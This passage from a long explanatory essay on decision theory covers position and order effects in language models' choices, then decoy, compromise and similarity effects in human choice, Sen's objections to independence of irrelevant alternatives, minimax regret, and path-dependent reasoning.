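| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first of two excellent résumés and the second of two weak ones. Their choices between colours showed a similar shift. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98 per cent of the time for every pair of colours.

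Several of the usual explanations don't fit these results. A model is unlikely to overlook or forget one of two colours in a single short question. *Bits or permutations* (2026) cites research which found that models favour certain answer letters in multiple-choice tests, but such labels can't explain the results of the colour task, where the models answered with the name of a colour. Models may have learned from human writing that people tend to put the best option first, but that wouldn't explain why they prefer the second of two weak résumés.

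Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares options with a standard it learned in training, and that an early position exaggerates the difference, so a good option looks better and a poor one worse. They admit that this doesn't easily explain their result with three options, where GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one from a set of plain colours at temperature 0. They describe this preference for the middle as a new finding in both people and machines, but Rubinstein and Salant cite a 1995 study by Nicholas Christenfeld, who found that people tend to take products from the middle of a grocery shelf.

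### How much worse is the inferior option?

To separate fragile preferences from indifference, Yin and colleagues collected 600 answers at temperature 1 for each of 24 pairs of options. The models significantly favoured one option in eight of the 12 pairs of colours and five of the 12 pairs of résumés. Yin and colleagues conclude that order can lead a model to select a strictly inferior option. A model that always takes the first option at temperature 0 will take its less preferred option in half of all presentations.

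This counts against maximising, because a strict maximiser takes the better option however small the difference. But the differences were small. In nine of the 13 pairs, the model chose its favourite no more than 57 per cent of the time, and the highest figure was about 66 per cent. Because Yin and colleagues selected close pairs, their experiment can't show how often order overturns a clear preference. When they compared options from neighbouring levels of quality, to check that the levels were distinct, the models chose the better option more often in every comparison.

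The average over both orders also may not reveal what a model really prefers. Suppose a model values two colours equally but gives one a larger bonus for coming first. It would choose that colour more often overall, which Yin and colleagues would call a fragile preference. We can't check for this by removing the order, because the colours have to be shown in some order.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) also find that order matters mainly when options are close. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. For models whose internal calculations are public, they could read the score behind each answer and see the effect of order even when the choice stayed the same. Moving an investment to a different position could change its score, but this changed the choice only when the model was nearly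 indifferent. The models still rejected investments that were clearly worse, and their rankings stayed fairly stable.

### Do better models show smaller effects?

The order of options can also affect the choices of larger or newer models. Yin and colleagues repeated the colour task with Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model from 2025. At temperature 1, it chose the first of two very suitable colours 91 per cent of the time, and the first of two unsuitable ones 2 per cent of the time.

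Reasoning before answering seems to help more. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds pronounced order effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but almost none in models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. That study measures performance on tasks, though, and a model that can work out the right answer is less likely to choose by position. When the options differ only in taste, more reasoning may not produce a reason to prefer either.

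The size of the effect also depends heavily on the task. In *PerSo* (2026), 15 models judged which of two people would be more persuasive, and 12 of them chose the first between 45 and 58 per cent of the time. The other three chose the second 60 to 65.5 per cent of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines 27 runs in which older models chose between texts by people and texts by machines. The share of choices that depended on position ranged from 8 to 84 per cent, with a median of 40. GPT-3.5 chose the second of two film summaries about nine times in ten in one run, but about half the time in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

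*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares people and language models choosing songs from lists in random order. When neither saw what others had recommended, people were more biased towards particular positions in the list than the models were.

### Averaging over orders

Researchers who study models' preferences usually try to cancel order effects by showing each option in every position equally often. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten responses that reflected different cultures. Across all models combined, position had a negligible effect on how often models chose each culture's response. But this combined result could hide strong effects in individual models, because a model that favours early positions can offset one that favours late positions.

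*Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a numerical ranking to each model's choices, asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers. If a model always takes the first option, each option wins half the time, so the two options rank as equally good. The paper argues that this is correct, because a model that is indifferent but has to choose can do so by position. As evidence, it compares rankings fitted with and without averaging. It adds that order effects become rarer as models get larger.

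Yin and colleagues' results show that a tie after averaging over both orders does not always mean that a model is indifferent. A model that chooses entirely by position will tie even if it has a fragile preference. Asking many times at a higher temperature can distinguish such a preference from indifference, though for most of the pairs they tested, the preference it revealed was slight.

Averaging across orders measures a model's preferences, but it doesn't protect someone who asks only once. An employer who shows a model two similar résumés in only one order may get a choice that depends entirely on that order. If she reverses the résumés and gets a different name, the model has only a weak preference, if any, between the candidates, and she will have to decide some other way.

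## Experiments in which a third option changes the choice between two

Researchers test for menu effects, which a strict maximiser never shows, by adding a third option to a choice between two. Most of these experiments describe products by two numbers, such as price and quality. Suppose one six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and is rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while another costs $2.60 and is rated 70. At first, half the customers buy each beer. The table uses invented market shares to show three ways a third beer could change this split.

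| Beer added | Share of $1.80 beer | Share of $2.60 beer | Share of new beer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | | |
| $1.80, rating 40 | 58% | 42% | 0% | Attraction |
| $3.40, rating 90 | 36% | 44% | 20% | Compromise |
| $1.75, rating 49 | 27% | 48% | 25% | Similarity |

In an *attraction effect*, the new beer is a *decoy*. It costs the same as the $1.80 beer and is worse, so nobody has a reason to buy it, but adding it makes people more likely to choose the $1.80 beer, which it resembles. Researchers call the $1.80 beer the *target* and the other original beer the *competitor*. The decoy is cheaper than the competitor, so it is not clearly the worse of those two. In a *compromise effect*, adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the option now in the middle. In a *similarity effect*, a new option that nearly copies an existing one takes customers mainly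 from that one.

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that a new option takes customers from the others in proportion to their existing shares. If 20 per cent buy the new beer, the two old ones should keep 40 per cent each. All three effects violate this condition. Under a weaker condition, *regularity*, adding an option never raises another option's share. In the table, only the attraction effect violates regularity, though a compromise effect would too if it raised the middle beer's share.

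Regularity matters more for maximising, because it holds for any group of maximisers. Each customer may have her own strict ranking, which may change from day to day for reasons unrelated to the menu. When a new beer is added, she either buys it or buys what she would have bought anyway. Nobody switches from one old beer to the other, so neither can gain sales.

People who maximise can still violate Luce's condition. If half the customers care mostly about price and half about quality, a copy of the cheap beer takes customers only from the first half, and everyone still gets her favourite. The compromise effect is harder to reconcile with maximising. For the $2.60 beer to gain share relative to the $1.80 one, some maximisers would have to like the most expensive beer best, the cheapest second and the middle one least. That ranking is possible but odd, and if nobody has it, a compromise effect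 is evidence against maximising even when neither original beer's share rises.

### Decoys for six products

In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disproved. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported that decoys violate it. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets, each described by two numbers. Different groups saw decoys in different positions. The target's share was higher with a decoy in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain across all 24 was 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent.

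Only about 2 per cent of choices went to the decoy. If nobody chooses the decoy, any share that one original option loses goes to the other, so any change in their shares violates regularity. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that such a violation would be uninteresting in itself, but the result was important because they had predicted which option would gain.

These figures compare groups, so although they suggest that some people would have chosen differently without the decoy, they don't show who or how many. A gain of nine points could come from nine people in a hundred switching to the target, or from 20 switching to it and 11 switching away.

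Researchers have to offer the same person both menus to see a reversal in her choices. Huber and colleagues asked 93 of their students to choose again two weeks later, with the decoys removed. In 109 cases a student switched between the target and the competitor. In 69 of these the student took the target only when the decoy was there, and in 40 only when it was absent. An attraction effect can't explain the 40, so students evidently switched for other reasons too, which probably account for a similar number of the 69. The remaining 29 are about 5 per cent of the 541 pairs of answers in which the student never took the decoy. The true effect may be larger, because students may have repeated their earlier choices.

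If a student chooses only once from each menu, we can't tell whether she responded to the decoy or just changed her mind. She would have to choose from each menu many times, as Tversky's students did with pairs of gambles. If she took the $1.80 beer in 5 of 20 choices from the pair, and in 15 of 20 when the decoy was there, her own choices would break regularity.

### The advantage of the middle

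Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the compromise effect and tested it together with the attraction effect on 372 marketing students. In the attraction test, 31 per cent of students chose a beer that cost $1.90 when there was no decoy. With a decoy that resembled it, 43 per cent did, and with a decoy that resembled its competitor, 19 per cent did. The measured effect is therefore 24 points if the two decoy conditions are compared with each other, but only 12 points if the first is compared with the condition without a decoy.

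Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two results, only one of which violates regularity. If many people choose the decoys, a target can be chosen more often with its own decoy than with its competitor's without exceeding its original share.

Simonson tested the compromise effect with five products. On average, an option's share was 17.5 points higher when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases. For example, 48 per cent of students chose a $299 television when it was in the middle, compared with 23 per cent when it was not.

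In the clearest case, students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 per cent chance. They also read about a third battery that they could not choose. When the third battery lasted 10 hours and had no risk of corrosion, the 12-hour battery was in the middle and 66 per cent chose it. When the third lasted 16 hours with a 6 per cent risk, only 40 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. The two available batteries were the same both times, and nobody could choose the third instead of either one. A group of maximisers with fixed rankings would therefore have divided in the same way each time.

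Being in the middle doesn't always help an option. Simonson gave each mouthwash one rating for fresh breath and one for killing germs. People chose a mouthwash with ratings of 80 and 60 47 per cent of the time when it was the middle of three options, 11 per cent when it was at one end of the range and 52 per cent when it was at the other, so the other options mattered at least as much as its position.

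### The magazine subscription

The best-known decoy comes from Dan Ariely's book *Predictably Irrational* (2008). Ariely asked business students to choose between two magazine subscriptions, one to the website alone and a more expensive one to both the website and the printed magazine. The website alone was chosen by 68 per cent, and both by 32 per cent. He then added a third option, the printed magazine alone, at the same price as both. With this option available, 16 per cent chose the website alone and 84 per cent chose both.

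Ariely's evidence came from one of his own classes. In 2004, Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan had reported a smaller effect with the same subscriptions. Of the 30 students who chose without the decoy, 43 per cent took the combined subscription, compared with 72 per cent of the 29 who chose with it. In groups of this size, each student accounts for more than three percentage points.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tried the example on much larger groups and found no attraction effect. The table shows how many people chose the combined subscription.

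| Participants | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 picnickers in Boston | 26% | 23% |
| 259 picnickers who could also buy nothing | 14% | 15% |
| 2,003 people browsing the web | 25% | 21% |

These repeats are imperfect copies of the original. About half of the picnickers who had the option of buying nothing chose it, which suggests that many had little interest in the magazine. On the web, 18 per cent of those who saw the decoy chose it, although the combined subscription added the website at the same price. Many of them may have clicked without reading. Still, an effect as large as the original rise from 32 to 84 per cent should produce some increase in a sample of 2,003, but the combined subscription's share fell.

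### How robust is the attraction effect?

Frederick and colleagues suspected that decoys work mainly when people compare numbers, and much less when they can see, taste or touch the options. The results of their 38 studies fit that suspicion.

| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers with a picture or description | 5 | 2 |
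| At least one feature without numbers | 27 | 0 |

One test, which was close to the tenant's problem, offered 256 people a small flat with a view of the ocean and a much larger one with a view of other flats. The large flat's share rose from 43 to 48 per cent when the choice also included a slightly smaller version of it with a dirty window, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The most direct comparison used the same gambles in two formats, showing the chances either as numbers or as shaded areas on a wheel. People chose between a 73 per cent chance of $197 and a 28 per cent chance of $516, with or without a decoy that offered a 23 per cent chance of $507. The decoy raised the $516 gamble's share from 14 to 28 per cent when the chances were shown as numbers, but only from 24 to 26 per cent when they were shown on a wheel. Even without the decoy, showing a wheel instead of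 numbers raised that share by ten points, a framing effect nearly as large as the decoy's effect with numbers.

One of the four successful experiments with numbers is weaker than the rest. In a web survey about televisions, the target's share was 29 per cent without the decoy and 28 per cent with it. Frederick and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the decoy was answering at random, and that each of the other options had received the same number of random answers. After they removed those answers, the target's share was 10 per cent without the decoy and 23 per cent with it.

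Yang and Lynn (2014) reported a larger set of failures in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. In 91 attempts with 23 kinds of product, they found 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected from the statistical power of their studies. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce four or five significant results in 91 attempts, so some of the 11 may be real. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, they found attraction effects no more often than chance would predict.

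Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that a decoy has little effect on someone who clearly prefers the target or the competitor, but that it matters when her preference is weak (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016). Many of the failed tests may have lacked people with weak preferences. Someone who likes cherry much better than grape will not switch to grape because a third drink is offered, and a group can split evenly between two flavours even if everyone in it has a strong preference.

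The reply makes the failures easier to explain, but it also limits what the successes show. Crosetto and Gaudeul say earlier work was clearly limited because researchers had studied only choices between nearly equal options. If decoys work only in such choices, a person swayed by a decoy gives up little by her own standards, and nothing if she values the two options equally.

### When a poor copy hurts the original

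Sometimes a decoy lowers the target's share, which Frederick and colleagues call a *repulsion effect*. They gave people cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a powdered soft drink. Adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share of normal grape from 53 to 39 per cent, a change just short of statistical significance. In another test, people chose between pictures of two brands of bottled water, and Volvic's share fell from 70 to 52 per cent when the researchers added a picture of a bottle called Duck Fart Spring Water. This was the only significant repulsion effect in the 27 tests.

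Frederick and colleagues suggest that one thing's bad qualities may make people like similar things less. They cite an example from David Kreps's economics textbook, in which thinking about mediocre French food makes excellent French food less appealing.

Repulsion is as hard to reconcile with maximising as attraction is. Few people chose the decoy in either test, so the competitor gained most of the share that the target lost, which also violates regularity. A maximiser could behave like this only if she learned something about the target from the decoy.

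Later studies have found more repulsion effects. According to *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, most come from perceptual tasks such as judging the sizes of rectangles, though researchers have recently found some in choices based on preference. The effect seems more likely when the features aren't shown as numbers. It also depends on where the options appear on the screen, which makes studies hard to compare.

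### Eliminating options by their features

Tversky's 1972 theory of *elimination by aspects* explains the similarity effect. The chooser picks a feature at random, favouring those that matter more to her, and eliminates every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left.

Suppose she gives "costs less than $2" a weight of 6 and "has a rating above 60" a weight of 4. She takes the cheaper of the two original beers 60 per cent of the time. When the near-copy at $1.75 joins them, "costs less than $2" still comes up first about 60 per cent of the time, but it leaves her with two beers. If she then separates them by trivial features of equal weight, she takes each about 30 per cent of the time. She still takes the $2.60 beer 40 per cent of the time, so it is now the one she takes most often. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) makes the same calculation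 for the Beethoven and Debussy recordings in Yildiz's example.

Kohli and Jedidi prove that the theory gives the same probabilities as a rule in which the chooser puts the features in a random order before she starts and then keeps to that order. On any one occasion, she therefore acts as if she had a strict ranking. She prefers options with the first feature, then, among those, options with the second, and so on. Her choice depends on the order in which she considers the features, but not on the order in which she meets the beers.

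The theory therefore obeys regularity and can't explain attraction effects. The decoy with a price of $1.80 and a rating of 40 has no desirable feature that the target lacks, so adding it doesn't change the probability of choosing either of the other two.

### Changing how much a difference matters

A decoy might instead change how large the difference between the original options seems. Without a decoy, the two beers are rated 50 and 70, so the $2.60 beer's 20-point advantage covers the whole range of ratings. A decoy rated 40 widens the range to 30 points, and the same advantage then covers only two thirds of it.

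Huber and colleagues tested this explanation with decoys that stretched the range by different amounts. If it were complete, a beer with a rating of 30 should have helped the target more than one with a rating of 40. Across the six products, moderate and extreme decoys each raised the target's share by 13 percentage points. They also tried decoys that fell between the two original options on the target's stronger feature, such as a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50. These might have drawn attention to price, but they raised the target's share by only four percentage points, which was not significant.

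Itamar Simonson and Tversky suggested in 1992 that people compare the rates at which options trade one attribute for another. Frederick and colleagues illustrate this with three cars. The first does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, the second does 35 and costs $35,000, and the third does 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, but moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second car looks like a bargain. A buyer can't calculate such a rate for the taste of a drink or the view from a window, which would explain why decoys work better with numbers.

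The attraction effect may not depend on presenting options as numbers. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments with options shown as points on scatterplots. Two gave good evidence of an attraction effect, and the third was inconclusive. But a scatterplot still shows quantities, so people can compare distances on it much as they would compare numbers.

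### Looking for a reason

Another explanation is that people who can't decide look for a reason they could give themselves or others. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) applies this idea to many kinds of decision. Someone who can't say whether price or quality matters more can still say that the target is better than the decoy, which nobody can dispute as a matter of taste. The middle option can be justified because it offers some of each attribute and is the safest guess when the chooser doesn't know what others value.

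Simonson tested this by telling half of his students that their choices would stay confidential. He told the others that the class would see their choices, with names attached, and might ask them to justify them. He measured the attraction effect by comparing an option's share when its own decoy was present with its share when its competitor's decoy was present. As he predicted, the effect was stronger in the second group, by 17 points on average. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points stronger, which does not support his prediction, but an earlier test with 147 students had found a significant difference.

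In another of Simonson's studies, students thought aloud as they chose. Those who took the target or the middle option tended to reason at greater length and find the decision harder. *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space* (Ariely and Wallsten, 1995) proposes that people look for an option that is clearly better than another because it simplifies the task. This could be consistent with Simonson's result, because people have most use for a simplification when the decision is hard.

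Some of the failures are hard to account for with the explanation by reasons. In one test by Frederick and colleagues, people chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a mouldy orange beside them. The mouldy orange gave people an obvious reason to choose the fresh one, but the fresh orange's share rose only from 62 to 63 per cent. Most people may already have known which fruit they wanted and so not needed a reason.

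*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that animals also show the attraction effect. Biologists have reported it in honeybees and slime moulds, which neither read numbers nor justify their choices. People may still use reasons or rates of exchange, but those cannot be the only causes of the effect.

How people read the options may also matter. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* cites evidence that repulsion may be more likely when people look back and forth between the features of one option than when they compare one feature across all the options. If so, the same decoy could help the target when a person compares all the prices first and hurt it when she reads about one beer at a time.

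## When a third option is a good reason to change one's mind

A strict maximiser would ignore the decoys in those experiments. But people sometimes switch from one option to another when a third appears and can give a good reason for switching, and whether they are still maximising depends on that reason.

### Learning from the menu

The best-known case comes from *Games and Decisions* (1957), by Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. A restaurant customer is offered steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter then comes back to apologise for forgetting to mention frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer changes his order to steak. According to Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009), he wants steak only if the restaurant is good, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

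The reasoning works even if frog's legs are a less reliable sign of a good kitchen. Suppose a well-cooked steak is worth 10 to him, a badly cooked one nothing, and the fish 6 whoever cooks it. He should order steak if the kitchen has more than a 60 per cent chance of being good. Half the restaurants in town are good, and three quarters of the good ones serve frog's legs, compared with a quarter of the others. If the menu has no frog's legs, the chance of a good kitchen is 25 per cent and the steak is worth 2.5 to him on average, so he orders the fish. If it has them, the chance is 75 per cent and the steak is worth 7.5, so he orders the steak. He maximises expected value both times, and changes his order only because his estimate of the steak has changed.

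Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, added cases of his own. In one that Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell, a woman agrees to have coffee with a man she met a few hours earlier. He then mentions that they could smoke marijuana instead, and she goes home because she doesn't want to have coffee with the sort of man who would suggest that.

In both cases the person is responding to the news, so it makes no difference whether the third option is still available. If the waiter returns to say that the frog's legs and snails have sold out, the customer can again choose only steak or fish, but he still wants steak. A comment on *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests applying independence only when the person has already considered all three options. The customer doesn't violate this narrower version, because once he knows what the kitchen can cook, taking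 frog's legs off the menu doesn't change his order.

### Manners and the last apple

In another of Sen's cases, a guest at a party takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, because he thinks it rude to take the only fruit of its kind. He would have taken an apple if there had been two.

The guest learns nothing about apples from seeing a second one. If someone else takes it first, he goes back to choosing a pear, whereas the restaurant customer still chooses steak after the frog's legs have gone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain the difference by what each person cares about. The customer wants a good steak, which we can describe without mentioning the rest of the menu. The guest wants to avoid taking the last apple, and we have to mention what else is on the tray to explain what that means.

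An observer can't always tell the two kinds of reason apart. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) mentions Sen's guest at a college tea party, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, and Daniel McFadden's remark that people in restaurants tend to order the second-cheapest wine. The guest doesn't want to seem greedy, while the wine drinker may believe that the cheapest bottle is undrinkable. If the cheapest wine sells out, the wine drinker has no reason to change her order, but if someone takes the largest slice of cake, the slice the guest wanted becomes the largest and he switches to a smaller one.

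How the menu came about can also matter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an example by Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu, in which a man reads the government's newspaper while several others are on sale. The government then bans all the others except one that mostly supports it, and he stops reading newspapers in protest. If the banned papers had gone bankrupt instead, he would have had the same two to choose from but no reason to protest.

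### Describing the options again

One reply is that the guest never changed his mind and we described his options badly. He ranks four options, from best to worst: an apple that leaves others behind, a pear that leaves others behind, the last apple, and the last pear. Each tray offers him two of these, and he takes the one he ranks higher. Steak from a doubtful kitchen and steak from a promising one are also different options. Under these descriptions, neither man violates independence.

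But the same move can excuse any choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that if the description of every option includes the whole menu, no choice can violate independence, because no option appears on two menus. Independence would then be useless as a standard. A customer who buys the $1.80 beer only when a worse one is also on offer could claim to want "a $1.80 beer next to a worse one". A tenant with cyclic preferences could claim that Mill Lane is a different flat when the alternative is Park Road than when it is Station Street.

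Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid this by asking, for each option, which menus make no relevant difference to it. For the guest, the apple counts as the same option on two trays if it is the last apple on both or on neither. He must therefore choose the same kind of fruit from one apple and three pears as from one apple and nine pears. If he doesn't, he can't justify the inconsistency by describing the fruit differently.

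But the observer can distinguish the options this way only by already knowing that the guest cares about taking the last fruit. Sen's main argument was that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Redescribing the options doesn't answer him, because it relies on that kind of knowledge.

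Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, tried to reconcile Sen's criticism with the usual theory. They let norms rule out some options and ask whether the person maximises over the rest. This fits the guest, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break a norm when they want something enough. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would never take the last pear. A list of forbidden options can't represent this, but a ranking of redescribed options can, by placing the last mango above an ordinary pear and the last pear below it.

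When someone violates independence, either she is incoherent or the observer has left out something she cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an observer can never rule out the second possibility. They are right, but some explanations are still better than others. The guest can explain his rule about the last apple and would probably like others to follow it. Few beer drinkers would say they care whether a worse beer is on the next shelf, and a drinker who denies caring gives us evidence that the decoy merely swayed her.

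### Rules that compare options with one another

Sometimes the third option changes the choice because the person judges each option against the others. Luce and Raiffa also described an arbitrator who looks at how far each side falls short of the most it could have got. To put their example in terms of money, suppose he is dividing £100 between two people and wants their shortfalls to be equal. He gives them £50 each, so both are £50 short. He then learns that the second person can't receive more than £50. An equal split would now give her the most she could get and leave the first person £50 short, so he changes the division to £75 and £25, which leaves both £25 short. Both divisions were possible before and after he learned of the limit, and he switched only because it ruled out some other divisions.

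*Minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, works in a similar way. It is for people who can't say how likely the possible outcomes are. An option's regret in a given situation is how much worse its result is than the result of the best available option. The chooser takes the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a stallholder at a fair doesn't know whether it will rain and has room for only one kind of stock. The table shows what she would earn from each kind, and the largest regret for each before and after her supplier offers umbrellas.

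| Stock | Sun | Rain | Largest regret without umbrellas | Largest regret with umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Sandwiches | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Umbrellas | 0 | 12 | | 10 |

Without umbrellas, the most she can earn is 10 in sun and 5 in rain. Ice cream could leave her 5 short of that in rain, and sandwiches 6 short in sun, so she chooses ice cream. With umbrellas available, the most she can earn in rain rises to 12. Ice cream could then leave her 12 short in rain, sandwiches 7 short in rain, and umbrellas 10 short in sun, so she chooses sandwiches. Adding umbrellas changes her choice between ice cream and sandwiches, even though she doesn't stock umbrellas.

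When she chooses between only umbrellas and ice cream, their largest regrets are 10 and 12, so she takes umbrellas. Between umbrellas and sandwiches, they are 4 and 7, so she also takes umbrellas. She therefore chooses sandwiches from all three options even though they lose to either rival alone. If she used successive choice, she would end up with umbrellas in every order, because they win both of their comparisons.

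An ordinary decoy wouldn't change her mind. Suppose the supplier also offers stale ice cream, which would earn 8 in sun and nothing in rain. It would never be the best stock to have, so it doesn't change how much she would regret choosing any of the others. An extra option changes those regrets only if it would sometimes earn more than everything else. Minimax regret therefore can't explain the attraction effect.

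Whether she has a good reason depends on why she uses the rule. If she would lie awake after missing a profit of 12, her disappointment is part of the outcome, and she can redescribe the options as the guest did. But if she uses the rule only because she can't put a probability on rain, it is hard to see why adding umbrellas should change her choice between ice cream and sandwiches, since it gives her no information about the weather or what those two would earn. If she compared only the worst outcome for each kind of stock, she would choose sandwiches from both menus, because the score for each wouldn't depend on the others.

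Minimax regret can also lead her to change her plan. Suppose she decides on sandwiches, sends the umbrellas back, and then has a last chance to change her order. She switches to ice cream if she considers only what she can still stock, but keeps the sandwiches if she still counts the profit she might have made on umbrellas. Counting that profit resembles the rule of never taking an option worse than one already turned down, and it also requires her to remember what is no longer available.

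The customer, the guest and the stallholder can all be immune to order effects. If they know the whole menu before they choose, they choose the same thing even if the waiter reads out the dishes in a different order, the host turns the tray round or the supplier rearranges his catalogue. Their rules, like that of the tenant who always takes the middle rent, depend on which options are available but not on their order, and so need more memory than maximising.

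### A ranking for every menu

Sen returned to these cases in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). His opening example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it herself. Sen argues that she may still be maximising. She ranks what he calls *comprehensive outcomes*, which include how the choice came about and who made it, as well as who ends up in which chair.

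On this view, a person's preferences can depend on the menu. A polite guest prefers a small slice of cake to a medium one, but prefers the medium slice when there is also a large one. Each time, he takes the slice he ranks highest given that menu. The argument for calling this maximising is that people have aims besides cake and comfort. If a theory let them maximise only those two, good manners would count as irrational.

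If every menu can have its own ranking, we can explain any choice by putting the chosen option at the top, which is the same difficulty as with free redescription. Kalai and colleagues try to make such explanations more demanding by asking how few rankings are enough. A collection of rankings explains a person's choices if, for every menu, at least one ranking places the option she chooses above the others on that menu. A strict maximiser needs only one ranking, while the restaurant customer needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

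A person's choices from a set of N options and its smaller menus can always be explained with at most N − 1 rankings. There is some option *b* that she doesn't choose from the full menu. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and *b* second. If she chooses something other than *b* from a menu, the ranking that starts with it explains her choice. If she chooses *b*, at least one option must be missing, because she doesn't choose *b* from the full menu. The ranking that starts with the missing option then puts *b* ahead of everything else on the menu.

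Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of choice rules that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. So it is striking if two rankings explain someone's choices among 50 dishes. With three options it means little, because two rankings are enough for any rule. For three flats, all 18 rules that violate independence need exactly two. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, the restaurant story is convincing partly because it is so easy to say which menus go with which ranking.

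The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices is also a poor guide to how sensible the person's reason is. A guest who always takes the second-largest of N possible slices requires the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded up, which is two rankings for four slices and ten for 1,000. With four slices numbered from largest to smallest, the rankings 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2 fit the guest's choices but have nothing to do with manners. Another simple rule is that of a voter who always chooses the middle candidate on a scale from left to right. Her rule fits in one sentence, but if there are 100 possible candidates and an odd number stand each time, explaining her choices takes more than 40 rankings and may take as many as 91.

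Other economists restrict how the menu may affect the choice. *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2019) lets the menu set a reference point, and people satisfy the usual conditions as long as that point stays the same. Rubinstein and Salant consider a traveller who first rules out any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price, then uses a more complicated judgement to choose from the rest. Suppose she prefers the Crown to the Anchor and the Anchor to the Bell, but the Bell has more stars than the Crown and costs less. If only the Crown and the Anchor are available, she takes the Crown. If the Bell is available too, she rules out the Crown and takes the Anchor.

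The traveller violates independence, but her choices can still be tested. If adding the Bell makes her switch from the Crown to the Anchor, she must never choose the Crown when the Bell is available. The guest at the tea party fails this test. He gives up the small slice when a large one is added to a small and a medium one, yet he takes the small slice when the only other one is large.

### Holding to independence

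Independence is most convincing when the chooser has neither learned anything nor broken a norm. A problem set from the University of Washington describes a customer who chooses chocolate cake from a menu of chocolate cake, lemon cake and ice cream. The waiter then says there is no ice cream, and the customer switches to lemon cake. Unless he has learned something about the kitchen from the missing ice cream, it is hard to think of a reason for the change.

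Someone who defends independence can accept what Sen says about the other cases. Once the descriptions include everything a person cares about, independence only requires her not to change her mind because of something she doesn't care about, and the restaurant customer and the polite guest both meet that requirement. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that we should correct a model that leaves out a person's motives, and they add that we should do so whether or not her choices violate independence. A guest who always took pears would look consistent even if he preferred apples and had never been offered more than one apple.

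Independence also protects people from manipulation by whoever writes the menu. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who does what is most moral unless it would harm her too much, in which case she does what is best for herself. Suppose a charity asks her for £5 or £50, and she gives £50. If the form also includes a box for giving all her savings, that becomes the most moral option, but it would harm her too much, so she gives £5. Two rankings explain her behaviour, just as two explain the restaurant customer's, but she has learned nothing from the extra box about what £50 would do for the charity or cost her. A rival fund-raiser who wanted her to keep her money for his own appeal could reduce her gift to £5 just by getting the box added to the form.

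## How the order of considerations can settle a verdict

The tenant considers reasons one after another, just as she views flats one after another. On the way home from Park Road she may think first of the balcony or first of the rent, and whichever she thinks of first can affect how she judges the other. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) worked out when the order of such thoughts can change a person's verdict. They adapted a model List had designed mainly for group decisions.

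### A verdict reached in steps

In the model, a person considers statements one at a time. One of them is the *target*, the statement she has to decide on, such as "Park Road is better than Mill Lane". The others are background facts and principles that bear on it. Her *initial disposition* on a statement is the judgement she would make if she considered it alone, and her *decision path* is the order in which she considers the statements.

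At each step she compares the new statement with those she has already accepted. If they imply the statement or its negation, she accepts whichever one they imply. Otherwise she follows her initial disposition. Gold and List call this the *modus ponens rule*, after the logical step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q".

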